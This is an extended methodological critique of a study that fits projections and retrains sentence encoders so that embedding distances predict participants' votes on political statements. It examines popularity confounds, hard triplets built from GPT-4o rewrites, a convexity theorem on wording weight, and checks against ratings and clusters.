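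The reported standard deviation for the main result is 0.4 points across five random seeds. This doesn't seem to include the uncertainty from the choice of test participants. For the basic-income conversation, with five people in the test group, the standard deviation across seeds is only 0.7 points. We would expect much more variation if each seed had selected a different five people, so the seeds probably changed only the fitting procedure.

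Very active voters also have a large influence within each test group, because accuracy counts every triplet equally. In the basic-income conversation, the unmodified encoder ordered 69.2% of the triplets correctly, but when Blair and colleagues averaged the accuracies of individual people, the result was 55.0%. For Brexit, accuracy was higher by person (69.9%) than by triplet (56.4%). The average by person is more relevant to an organiser who wants the method to work for most participants.

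Blair and colleagues report results by person only for cosine similarity on the unmodified and retrained encoders, not for the projection. Retraining improved accuracy by 3.4 points averaged over datasets, but by only 2.0 points averaged over all 442 people. Accuracy improved for 52% of participants, fell for 31% and stayed the same for the rest. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹). The projection's larger gain probably helps a larger share of people, but we can't tell how large a share from averages over triplets.

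### Predicting what everyone likes

Splitting the data by participant keeps each test participant's votes out of the fit, but not the statements they voted on. Everyone in the surveys rated the same short list, so the training participants had rated every statement used in the test. A method could exploit this by ranking the statements on their average rating in the training group and predicting that order for everyone, regardless of what each test participant wrote.

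Such a ranking can be quite accurate. Suppose 60% of people agree with statement A and 40% agree with statement B, and that a person's two votes are independent. Then 36% of people agree with A and disagree with B, and 16% do the opposite. Only these people's votes produce a triplet, so predicting that everyone prefers A is right 0.36/0.52 = 69% of the time. If the approval rates are 70% and 30%, it is right 84% of the time. The projection's accuracy of 77.6% is between these two figures.

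A projection can learn which statements are popular, for example by placing widely liked statements near the middle of the participants' positions or unpopular ones far from everybody. With more than 15,000 adjustable weights, it has ample capacity to do this for five statements. Cosine similarity on an unmodified encoder can't learn popularity this way because it doesn't use the training votes. The difference between 65.2% and 77.6% could therefore come from better predicting what people like in general, what a particular person likes, or both.

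Blair and colleagues found that a version of the scorer without the length terms was just as accurate on natural votes. Its accuracy could still come from differences in how popular the statements are. If the participants' projected texts all share a component in some direction, a statement that points the same way gets a higher inner product with every participant.

Their paper includes no baseline that ranks statements by overall approval, though one would be useful. When Marble and Tyler tested ideal points on the public, they also tested a model that used only each policy's popularity. Ideal points improved on guessing by more than twice as much as they improved on that model.

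Two simple tests would help separate the effects. The first gives each test participant someone else's text. If accuracy fell from 77.6% to 55%, the projection would be relying mostly on the individual's view, but if it fell only to 74%, the projection would be relying mostly on popularity. The second test hides a group of statements along with the test participants, so that every test triplet compares two statements with no votes in the training data. This would also show how well the method handles new statements, which is where an organiser needs it most. A projection could still predict that a new statement will be popular because it resembles other popular statements, so the test with exchanged texts would remain informative.

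The three Remesh datasets are the best test for an effect beyond popularity, because each has hundreds of statements or more and each participant voted on only a small sample. In Campus protests, participants have an average of 74 triplets each, which takes at least about 17 votes for a typical participant. Each of the 1,011 statements therefore received roughly five votes, too few to estimate its popularity well. The Remesh test groups are also large, with 266 of the 442 test participants. On these datasets, the projection raised the average accuracy from 65.6% to 72.9%. This gain of 7.3 points is smaller than the overall gain but harder to attribute to popularity.

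The second abortion survey has a further problem. Its participants explained their response to each statement instead of writing a general opinion, and these explanations serve as their anchors. Someone may, for example, explain why they gave a restrictive law a low rating. If that explanation remains in the anchor when the scorer ranks the same statement, the scorer has information that an organiser would not normally have before the vote. In a separate test on ratings, Blair and colleagues removed the explanation of the rating they were predicting, but they describe no such step for the triplets. Accuracy on this dataset rose by 15 points, the largest gain among the three surveys.

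### Distances and ratings

Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their main test covers only the order of statements for one person at a time, not whether distances are comparable between people. Nobody can observe people's utilities to compare them with the distances directly, but the survey ratings from 0 to 6 provide an indirect check.

For each rating, Blair and colleagues averaged the embeddings of everything the participant had written except the explanation of that rating, and calculated the cosine similarity between this average and the statement. They compared the similarities with the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated.

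| Survey | Unmodified encoder | Retrained encoder | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first group | 0.436 | 0.614 | 0.626 |
| Abortion, second group | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.721 |
| Chatbots | 0.254 | 0.385 | 0.331 |

The projection tracks the ratings much better than the unmodified encoder in both abortion surveys. In the first of these, however, it is hardly better than the retrained encoder, and for chatbots it is worse. Opinions of personalised chatbots may depend less on stable values than opinions of abortion do, but the test can't confirm this.

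The two abortion surveys each had 100 participants, who rated five statements in one survey and ten in the other. The correlations use all 500 and 1,000 ratings, including those of the people whose votes determined the projection. They therefore don't test the projection on held-out people, and its correlations are probably too high. This matters less for the retrained encoder, because its training used synthetic texts.

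Popularity could also raise these correlations, since they combine the ratings of all the statements in a survey. If everyone gives one statement a 5 and another a 1, a scorer that places the first near everybody and the second far from everybody will match the ratings well without distinguishing between participants. Calculating the correlation separately for each statement would be more informative, because it would show whether the people whose texts are closest to a statement also rate it highest. An organiser who wants to predict how many people will support a draft needs this comparison between people.

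The test also measures the cosine similarity of the projected texts, but the fit used their squared distance, and the two measures can give different orders. The correlation is therefore evidence that the projected space contains information about ratings, but it does not directly test the distances used to score the triplets.

### Do people in the same cluster agree with each other?

An organiser might use the projection to find groups of like-minded people. Blair and colleagues tested this on Remesh. They averaged the embeddings of each participant's comments and divided the participants into 3, 5, 8 or 10 clusters. They then measured the difference, in percentage points, between how often people agreed with comments from their own cluster and how often they agreed with comments from other clusters, counting only the comments each person had voted on.

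Popularity can't explain this result so easily. Suppose there are two clusters, and everybody agrees with 80% of the comments from one and 60% of those from the other. The difference between agreement with one's own cluster's comments and with the other cluster's is then +20 points for members of the more popular cluster and −20 for members of the other, so the average over the two clusters is zero. This comparison therefore comes closer than the other tests to measuring whether distances match people with views they share.

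Over the twelve combinations of dataset and number of clusters, the difference averaged 5.6 points with the unmodified encoder, 6.7 with the retrained encoder and 6.6 with the projection. When Blair and colleagues randomly reassigned people to clusters, the difference stayed within half a point of zero. All three spaces therefore contain some information about who agrees with whom. The projection improves on the unmodified encoder by only 1.0 point, and the 95% interval, from −1.3 to 3.1 (p = 0.38), includes both a slight loss and a useful improvement.

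Blair and colleagues write in their discussion that the difference is significantly larger with both the retrained encoder and the projection. Their figures support this for the retrained encoder, whose gain of 1.1 points has an interval from 0.4 to 1.8, but not for the projection. Even the encoder's interval may be too narrow, because it treats the twelve combinations as separate observations. They all come from the same three groups of people, and dividing a group into eight clusters instead of five doesn't add participants.

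The average hides large differences between the datasets:

| Dataset | Encoder or projection | 3 clusters | 5 clusters | 8 clusters | 10 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus protests | Unmodified encoder | 9.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| | Projection | 9.5 | 11.5 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Foreign intervention | Unmodified encoder | 2.4 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| | Projection | 10.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Right to assemble | Unmodified encoder | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
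| | Projection | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

For foreign intervention, the projection is much better with three or five clusters and much worse with eight or ten. This may be because it separates a few broad groups well but splits them further along directions that don't matter to the participants. For the right to assemble, people agreed with about 78% of the comments from their own cluster, and there was little disagreement for any method to detect.

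This test, too, used all the participants, including those whose votes determined the projection. That should have given the projection an advantage over the unmodified encoder, so the small average gain is a reason for caution. An organiser who plans to form discussion groups from projected distances should check the clusters against votes as well as looking at triplet accuracy, and should try several numbers of clusters before trusting any one division.

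Blair and colleagues describe the embedding as an imperfect representation of preferences that can help people make sense of a discussion and bring out diverse views. They warn against treating it as a perfect record of anyone's considered judgement or basing binding decisions on it. Their test results support that warning, since the projection misordered more than one triplet in ten even on the dataset with the highest accuracy. A participant can't correct such an error if the organiser never asks for a vote.

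### People with no text and people with a few choices

Other researchers have tested ideal-point models on hidden choices without using participants' texts as anchors. In the colour study described earlier, Canal and colleagues learned one metric shared by all 48 people and an ideal point for each. Their model can't place someone who hasn't made any comparisons, so its predictions can be tested only on hidden comparisons by people whose other comparisons were used to find their ideal points.

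Chen and colleagues report two measures for PAL, their model that describes each person as a mixture of prototypes. "Seen accuracy" is accuracy on new comparisons by people who were in the training data, and "unseen accuracy", the harder test, is accuracy on comparisons by people who were not. PAL still needs some of a new person's comparisons to find their mixture, so its unseen users are not as unfamiliar as the test participants of Blair and colleagues.

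| Test | What the model knows about the person |
|---|---|
| Colours | Other comparisons by the same person |
| PAL, seen users | Other comparisons by the same person, used in training |
| PAL, unseen users | A few comparisons, used only to find the person's mixture |
| Projection | The person's own text, but no votes |

The colour study supports one assumption behind the projection, that people can share a metric while having different ideal points. But it was a favourable case, because its few features already described how the colours look, leaving no large nuisance component to remove. The study is therefore weaker evidence that the projection can find a few useful directions among hundreds.

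PAL's tests include something close to the missing popularity baseline. With one prototype, everyone has the same ideal point, so the model can learn only a common preference. On the real dataset of summaries, that version did almost as well as the versions with five and ten prototypes, so nearly all of the model's success came from shared preferences. If Blair and colleagues had reported only the version with several prototypes in such a test, readers could have mistaken a common preference for successful personalisation.

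PAL did much better on the dataset of people who preferred longer or shorter summaries, which shows that it can find two groups when they exist, but the researchers had built those groups into the data. Political opinions might divide people as cleanly on a question such as abortion, but probably not on most topics in a consultation.

In the 2025 comparison in *SynthesizeMe*, PAL's accuracy on Chatbot Arena users was at most 61%. This is well below the projection's 77.6%, but it doesn't show that a projection would do better on the same users. The researchers deliberately chose difficult comparisons, and choosing between two good chatbot answers can be close to a coin toss even for the person choosing. Every triplet in the benchmark of Blair and colleagues, by contrast, contains two statements that the participant rated differently. We also don't know how close 77.6% is to the best possible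 accuracy, because Blair and colleagues report no test in which participants voted on the same statements twice. If people often changed their votes, even a perfect model of their views would predict many of the triplets incorrectly.

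## Tests that set stance against wording

Ordinary votes are a poor test of whether a scorer measures stance or wording, because people who share a stance often share wording. Suppose that in 90 of 100 triplets, the statement closer to the participant in stance is also closer in wording. A scorer that uses only stance and one that uses only wording then rank the statements the same way in those 90, so their accuracies can differ by at most 10 percentage points. More votes of the same kind would make both accuracy estimates more precise but wouldn't widen the gap.

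The other ten triplets would separate the two scorers, but someone would have to read the statements to find them. Blair and colleagues instead construct hard triplets, in which stance and wording always conflict, so a scorer that uses only stance gets them all right and one that uses only wording gets none right.

### Rewriting what participants wrote

For each anchor, GPT-4o writes a reworded text and a reversed text like the ones in the legal example. The prompt's example anchor says renewable energy must come before everything else. The reworded text begins "Fossil fuel dependence is our greatest threat", and the reversed text says that renewable energy "should NOT be prioritized above all else". A scorer is right if it places the reworded text closer to the anchor.

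Blair and colleagues measured the contrast in wording on 2,000 synthetic opinions rewritten with the same prompt. For each rewritten text, they divided the number of words it shares with the anchor by the number that appear in either text. This overlap averaged 0.70 for reversed texts and 0.12 for reworded ones.

The test set has 875 hard triplets, up to 100 from each of the eleven datasets. For four unmodified encoders, the table compares the accuracy of cosine similarity on these triplets with its accuracy on participants' votes.

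| Encoder | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

An encoder with no information about stance or wording would score about 50%. BGE-large scores 6.3% because wording nearly always outweighs stance in its embeddings.

Other researchers have found the same weakness with simpler sentences. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", whose embeddings have a high cosine similarity. It attributes this to encoders learning what words mean from the words around them, which tend to be the same for opposites. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that, in a simple example, most general-purpose encoders fail to place a sentence much closer to a paraphrase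 than to its negation.

Encoders can still retrieve many arguments for the wrong side when told which stance to look for. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave encoders a claim together with an instruction to find arguments for or against it. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three they tested, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Adding a second model that read the query and each argument together, which takes far more computing, only reduced this to 38.5%.

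Blair and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of cosine similarity on natural votes comes almost entirely from the nuisance component. The hard triplets don't establish this, because they make the difference in wording much larger than it usually is. Suppose the stance part of an embedding always adds 0.05 to the margin of the correct statement. In natural triplets, where neither statement copies the anchor, wording might add anything from −0.03 to 0.03. Cosine similarity would be right every time, and only because of stance. In a hard triplet, wording might contribute −0.3, and the same encoder would be wrong every time. So the low scores show that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict strongly, but not how much wording contributes to ordinary predictions.

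### Four scorers fitted to the same votes

The hard triplets are more informative about scorers fitted to votes. Blair and colleagues compared the ideal-point scorer with three alternatives that each drop one of its assumptions. They fitted all four scorers to participants' votes, using frozen sentence-T5-XL embeddings and no hard triplets.

| Scorer | Formula | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
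|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, one shared linear map | −‖Lᵀψ(a) − Lᵀψ(x)‖² | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Distance, shared nonlinear map | −‖φ(ψ(a)) − φ(ψ(x))‖² | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| Distance, separate linear maps | −‖Lₐᵀψ(a) − Lₓᵀψ(x)‖² | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Inner product, one shared linear map | Lᵀψ(a) · Lᵀψ(x) | 77.9% | 73.3% |

Here φ is a small neural network, and Lₐ and Lₓ are separate projections for anchors and statements. The nonlinear map does worse on both tests, probably because its extra flexibility lets it fit accidental patterns in the training votes.

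On natural votes, the accuracies of the other three scorers are within 0.9 points of each other, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points across random seeds. An analyst choosing by accuracy on natural votes would pick the inner product, which is 7.8 points worse than distance on the hard triplets.

The first row also shows that the encoder contains much more information about stance than cosine similarity uses. The embeddings are the same ones on which cosine similarity got 48.3%. Most of the improvement needs only one dimension, as the rank sweep by Blair and colleagues shows:

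| Rank | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard triplets | 74.0% | 76.4% | 79.2% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 80.3% |

A single direction with the distance formula thus does slightly better than the 20-dimensional inner product.

Blair and colleagues take the comparison as support for the ideal-point model, but the hard triplets partly build in its assumptions, because the correct answer is always a restatement of the anchor. With one shared map, nothing can score higher than an exact copy of the anchor, so a close restatement should also do well, whereas separate maps can place even an exact copy far from the anchor. This difference matters much less for natural votes, because people seldom vote on restatements of what they wrote. The hard triplets therefore show that the shared map handles restatements better, but they don't test whether people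 like their own stated position best.

The reason the inner product does worse is less clear. Blair and colleagues suggest that the lengths of projected statements encode quality, but this doesn't fit their own breakdown of the margins very well. On the hard triplets, the length terms favoured the reversed text, which is the wrong answer, on average in nine of the eleven datasets. The length terms might still help during fitting, because without them the inner product can represent a statement's popularity only through direction. For someone with an unpopular view, a direction that mostly represents popularity could then outweigh their stance.

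### The effect of hard triplets on the weight of wording

If hard triplets expose a scorer's reliance on wording, training on them might reduce it. Blair and colleagues prove a theorem about this for scorers in which the weight on the nuisance component can vary. The margin of such a scorer is

Δ_B + wΔ_T

where Δ_T is the nuisance term of the cosine margin, w is its weight, and Δ_B is a version of the preference term in which a fixed matrix B may emphasise some directions of the preference subspace S. Cosine similarity is the case with w = 1 and no special emphasis. With w = 0, the scorer ignores everything outside S. The risk is the average Bradley-Terry loss over all triplets:

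R(w) = E[log(1 + e^(−Δ_B − wΔ_T))]

The theorem assumes that wording tends to favour the wrong text. More exactly, among triplets whose three texts have the same components inside S, the average of Δ_T must never be positive, and for some of these groups it must be negative. Then

R(w) < R(1) for every w with 0 ≤ w < 1

so any reduction in the nuisance weight, down to zero, lowers the risk. The proof has four steps:

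1. For each triplet, the margin is linear in w, and the loss is a convex function of the margin. An average of convex functions is convex, so R is convex, and its slope never decreases as w grows.
2. The slope at zero is R′(0) = E[−Δ_T / (1 + e^(Δ_B))]. Taking the derivative inside the average is legitimate because Δ_T always lies between −2 and 2 for embeddings of length one.
3. Within a group of triplets with the same components inside S, Δ_B is constant, so the factor −1/(1 + e^(Δ_B)) is a fixed negative number. It multiplies an average of Δ_T that is zero or negative, so the product is zero or positive. Since it is positive for some groups, R′(0) > 0.
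4. By the first step, the slope is then positive all the way from 0 to 1, so the risk rises over that whole range.

The two-number example from the section on fitting a projection has a preference term of 0.72 and a nuisance term of −1.28. Its loss is 1.01 at w = 1, 0.40 at w = 0, and 0.13 at w = −1.

The risk is convex in w and its slope at zero is positive, so any minimum on such data is at a negative weight. If wording favours the wrong text in every triplet, there is no minimum, because the risk keeps falling as w becomes more negative. A scorer with a negative weight penalises similar wording, so it would rank a paraphrase of the participant's text above an exact copy. This would make predictions worse on natural votes, where similar wording usually goes with a similar stance. Blair and colleagues therefore stop training early.

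The theorem is only a rough guide to what happens when an encoder is retrained. The theorem covers a change to one weight with the embeddings held fixed, while retraining changes the embeddings. The proof also never uses the assumption that the preferred text shares the anchor's stance, so it explains why training would reduce reliance on wording but not why the encoder would get better at recognising stance.

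### Retraining the encoder

Blair and colleagues made their training triplets from synthetic opinions:

1. They collected 2,000 political and social issues from two existing datasets, using GPT-4o-mini to filter out unsuitable ones.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each issue, from strongly supportive to strongly opposed.
3. GPT-4o rewrote opinions from this pool with the same prompt that produced the test triplets.
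4. They adjusted the encoder with LoRA, a method that adds small low-rank changes to some of a model's weights. The loss was the Bradley-Terry loss on cosine margins.

Retraining sentence-T5-XL on 750 triplets took 46 steps, about one pass through the data, and less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The next table gives the retraining results, with gains in percentage points over the unmodified encoders.

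| Retrained encoder | Natural triplets | Gain | Hard triplets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 68.6% | 3.4 | 80.0% | 31.7 |
| e5-large-v2 | 63.0% | 2.6 | 78.7% | 51.9 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 61.1% | 1.9 | 32.8% | 26.5 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 58.6% | 0.8 | 27.4% | 19.2 |

The method helps all four encoders, but two of them still get most hard triplets wrong. Very little of the improvement carries over to votes. For example, e5-large-v2 gains 52 points on hard triplets but less than 3 on natural ones. This may be because natural triplets seldom contain such a sharp conflict between stance and wording, or because reversing a sentence teaches the encoder only a small part of what divides real participants. When GPT-4o classified the retrained sentence-T5-XL's remaining errors on natural votes, it attributed 61% to surface similarity and another 17% to subtle differences in values.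 The 61% figure suggests that the problem the method targets is far from solved.

### Changing the training triplets

Blair and colleagues also trained on ordinary correlated triplets, in which the preferred text shares both the anchor's stance and its wording. With the best training settings for this data, they scored 67.0% on natural triplets and 59.3% on hard ones. About half of the 3.4-point gain on votes therefore doesn't depend on setting stance against wording.

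A hard triplet is difficult both because the preferred text uses different words from the anchor and because the other text reuses the anchor's words. To separate these effects, the researchers had GPT-4o write an easy counterpart to each text for 2,000 anchors. They then trained sentence-T5-XL on each combination of hard and easy texts, using the settings they had chosen for hard triplets.

| Preferred text | Other text | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
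|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Anchor's wording | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| Anchor's wording | Anchor's wording | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| New wording | New wording | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Anchor's wording | New wording | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No retraining | | 65.2% | 48.3% |

Most of the gain on hard triplets comes from texts that reverse the anchor's stance but keep its wording. On natural votes, combining both kinds of difficulty works better than using either alone.

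In the fourth row, accuracy on hard triplets surprisingly rose by 23 points even though wording pointed to the correct answer throughout training. This reversed the theorem's condition, so nothing in the training favored a lower nuisance weight. The encoder must have become better at representing stance, which the theorem doesn't cover. Its accuracy on natural votes fell below that of the unmodified encoder, so doing better on hard triplets doesn't guarantee better predictions of votes. The much lower figure of 59.3% for the first set of correlated triplets came from training with a tenth of the learning rate and slightly different rewrites.

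In another experiment, they swapped the preferred and rejected texts in a random share of the training triplets, to imitate mistakes by the language model.

| Share of triplets swapped | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 68.5% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| 50% | 65.6% | 48.6% |
| 70% | 63.3% | 34.6% |
| 90% | 61.2% | 17.3% |

When 50% of the labels are wrong, they contain no information about which text is preferred, and the encoder performs about as well as it does without retraining. The gains therefore come from the labels, not just from exposure to political opinions. A few wrong labels do little harm, especially on natural votes.

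Blair and colleagues consider this consistent with their theorem, because its condition only has to hold on average. But the average must be taken among triplets with the same components inside S, and swapped triplets have different components there because the text labelled as preferred takes the opposite stance. Among swapped triplets, wording favours that text, which violates the condition. The theorem's conclusion can still hold. In the two-number example, the slope at zero stays positive if fewer than about a third of the triplets are swapped, and this limit approaches one half when the preference terms are small.

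Sparacino and colleagues observed a different overcorrection. When they trained encoders only against arguments on the right topic with the wrong stance, the encoders gave too little weight to topic. Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved far fewer arguments for the wrong side, but in one validation set the share with the right stance on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Adding off-topic arguments to the training data reduced these topic errors, but for the two weaker encoders it also brought back many of the stance errors. Blair and colleagues' test wouldn't detect this problem, because all three texts in each hard triplet concern the same topic. An organiser would notice it if statements about buses and housing were grouped together because both opposed the council.

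### Fitting the projection to the retrained encoder

An organiser who has votes on the topic can combine the two methods by retraining the encoder on synthetic triplets and then fitting a projection to its output. Blair and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on hard triplets from 81.1% to 87.4%, while accuracy on natural triplets stayed almost the same, at 78.0%. Accuracy on hard triplets did not fall for any dataset, and it rose most for the Remesh discussion of the right to assemble, from 71.8% to 83.6%.

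Their explanation is that choosing the penalty on natural validation votes lets some nuisance directions into the projection. Retraining weakens those directions beforehand, so fewer get in.

The two fitted subspaces share most of their directions but differ in a few. Blair and colleagues think the directions found only in the first projection probably contain the nuisance signal, and they cite the angles between the subspaces as evidence. The angles are compatible with this but don't show what those directions represent.

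They also report that retraining made the inner-product part of the margin on hard triplets 1.8 to 5.9 times as large in most datasets. This is weak evidence, because doubling every entry of L multiplies all margins by four without changing any ranking. Accuracy on hard triplets rises up to rank 20 and falls by less than a point by rank 100, so the rank sweep gives no sign that extra directions mainly add nuisance.

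A simpler explanation is that the retrained encoder was already trained on this type of triplet. To test their hypothesis, Blair and colleagues could keep the original encoder and choose the penalty using hard triplets made from the validation participants' texts. If natural validation votes are the problem, accuracy on the remaining hard triplets should rise. They could also remove the directions found only in the first projection and check whether its mistakes disappear.

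### A language model as the judge of stance

GPT-4o wrote the rewritten texts, and no participant voted on them. The test assumes that GPT-4o preserved the stance in one text and reversed it in the other. If it failed in 10% of the triplets, a perfect scorer would get only 90%, and a measured accuracy of 81.1% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 89%, provided the scorer's mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4o's. Random failures would therefore understate a good scorer's accuracy. Systematic failures are more worrying, because a scorer could learn to group opinions as GPT-4o does.

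Rewriting texts to change their labels is an older practice that people originally did by hand. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) describes how models trained on both the original and the revised texts rely less on irrelevant words and often do better on unfamiliar data. But *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) proves, for a simple linear model, that training on such edits can increase the error if the edits change too few of the features that matter. GPT-4o may reverse many opinions by adding "not" or replacing a word with its opposite. An encoder could learn to detect those changes and still miss disagreements between people who never directly contradict each other.

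Machine-made edits add another risk. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that a model trained on such edits may still depend on irrelevant features if the machine has to infer the most likely context of a text. GPT-4o does something similar when it infers the values behind a short comment. The reworded text in the legal example, which no longer says that anything should be legal, may be a case of this.

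An encoder may also recognise a reversed text without comparing it with the anchor. Sparacino and colleagues warn that negating an argument can make it conflict with known facts, which an encoder could learn to detect, so they told their language model to accept the facts in an argument but deny that they support the claim. Reversed political opinions can also sound odd. The reversed text in the legal example says that religion has a place in politics "if we truly want to be free", a combination of views that few people would express in those words. If many reversed texts are odd, an encoder could do well by placing odd texts far from everything. Using the reversed texts as anchors and rewriting them in turn would test for this, because the odd text would then be closer to the correct answer.

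Blair and colleagues checked whether the retrained encoder depends on one prompt or one language model. They replaced the training prompt with two alternatives and, separately, had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the training texts. Accuracy on hard triplets stayed between 79.2% and 80.6%, so the encoder hasn't merely learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's writing. But all the prompts specify the same contrast, and GPT-4o always generated the test triplets from the original prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how the encoder would handle disagreements that people express in other ways.

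The projection's 81.1% is in this respect more impressive than the retrained encoder's 80.0%, because the projection was fitted only to people's votes, without any rewritten texts. It did have some help, since the hard triplets seem to include texts by people whose votes were used to fit it. The four people in Seattle's test group wrote too few texts to supply that conversation's share of the triplets. The two figures also appear to be averaged differently. The 81.1% gives each dataset equal weight, and weighting by the number of triplets would reduce it to about 79%. An organiser could avoid relying on the language model's judgement by asking participants to vote on rewritten versions of their own comments and measuring how often they accept the reworded text and reject the reversed one.
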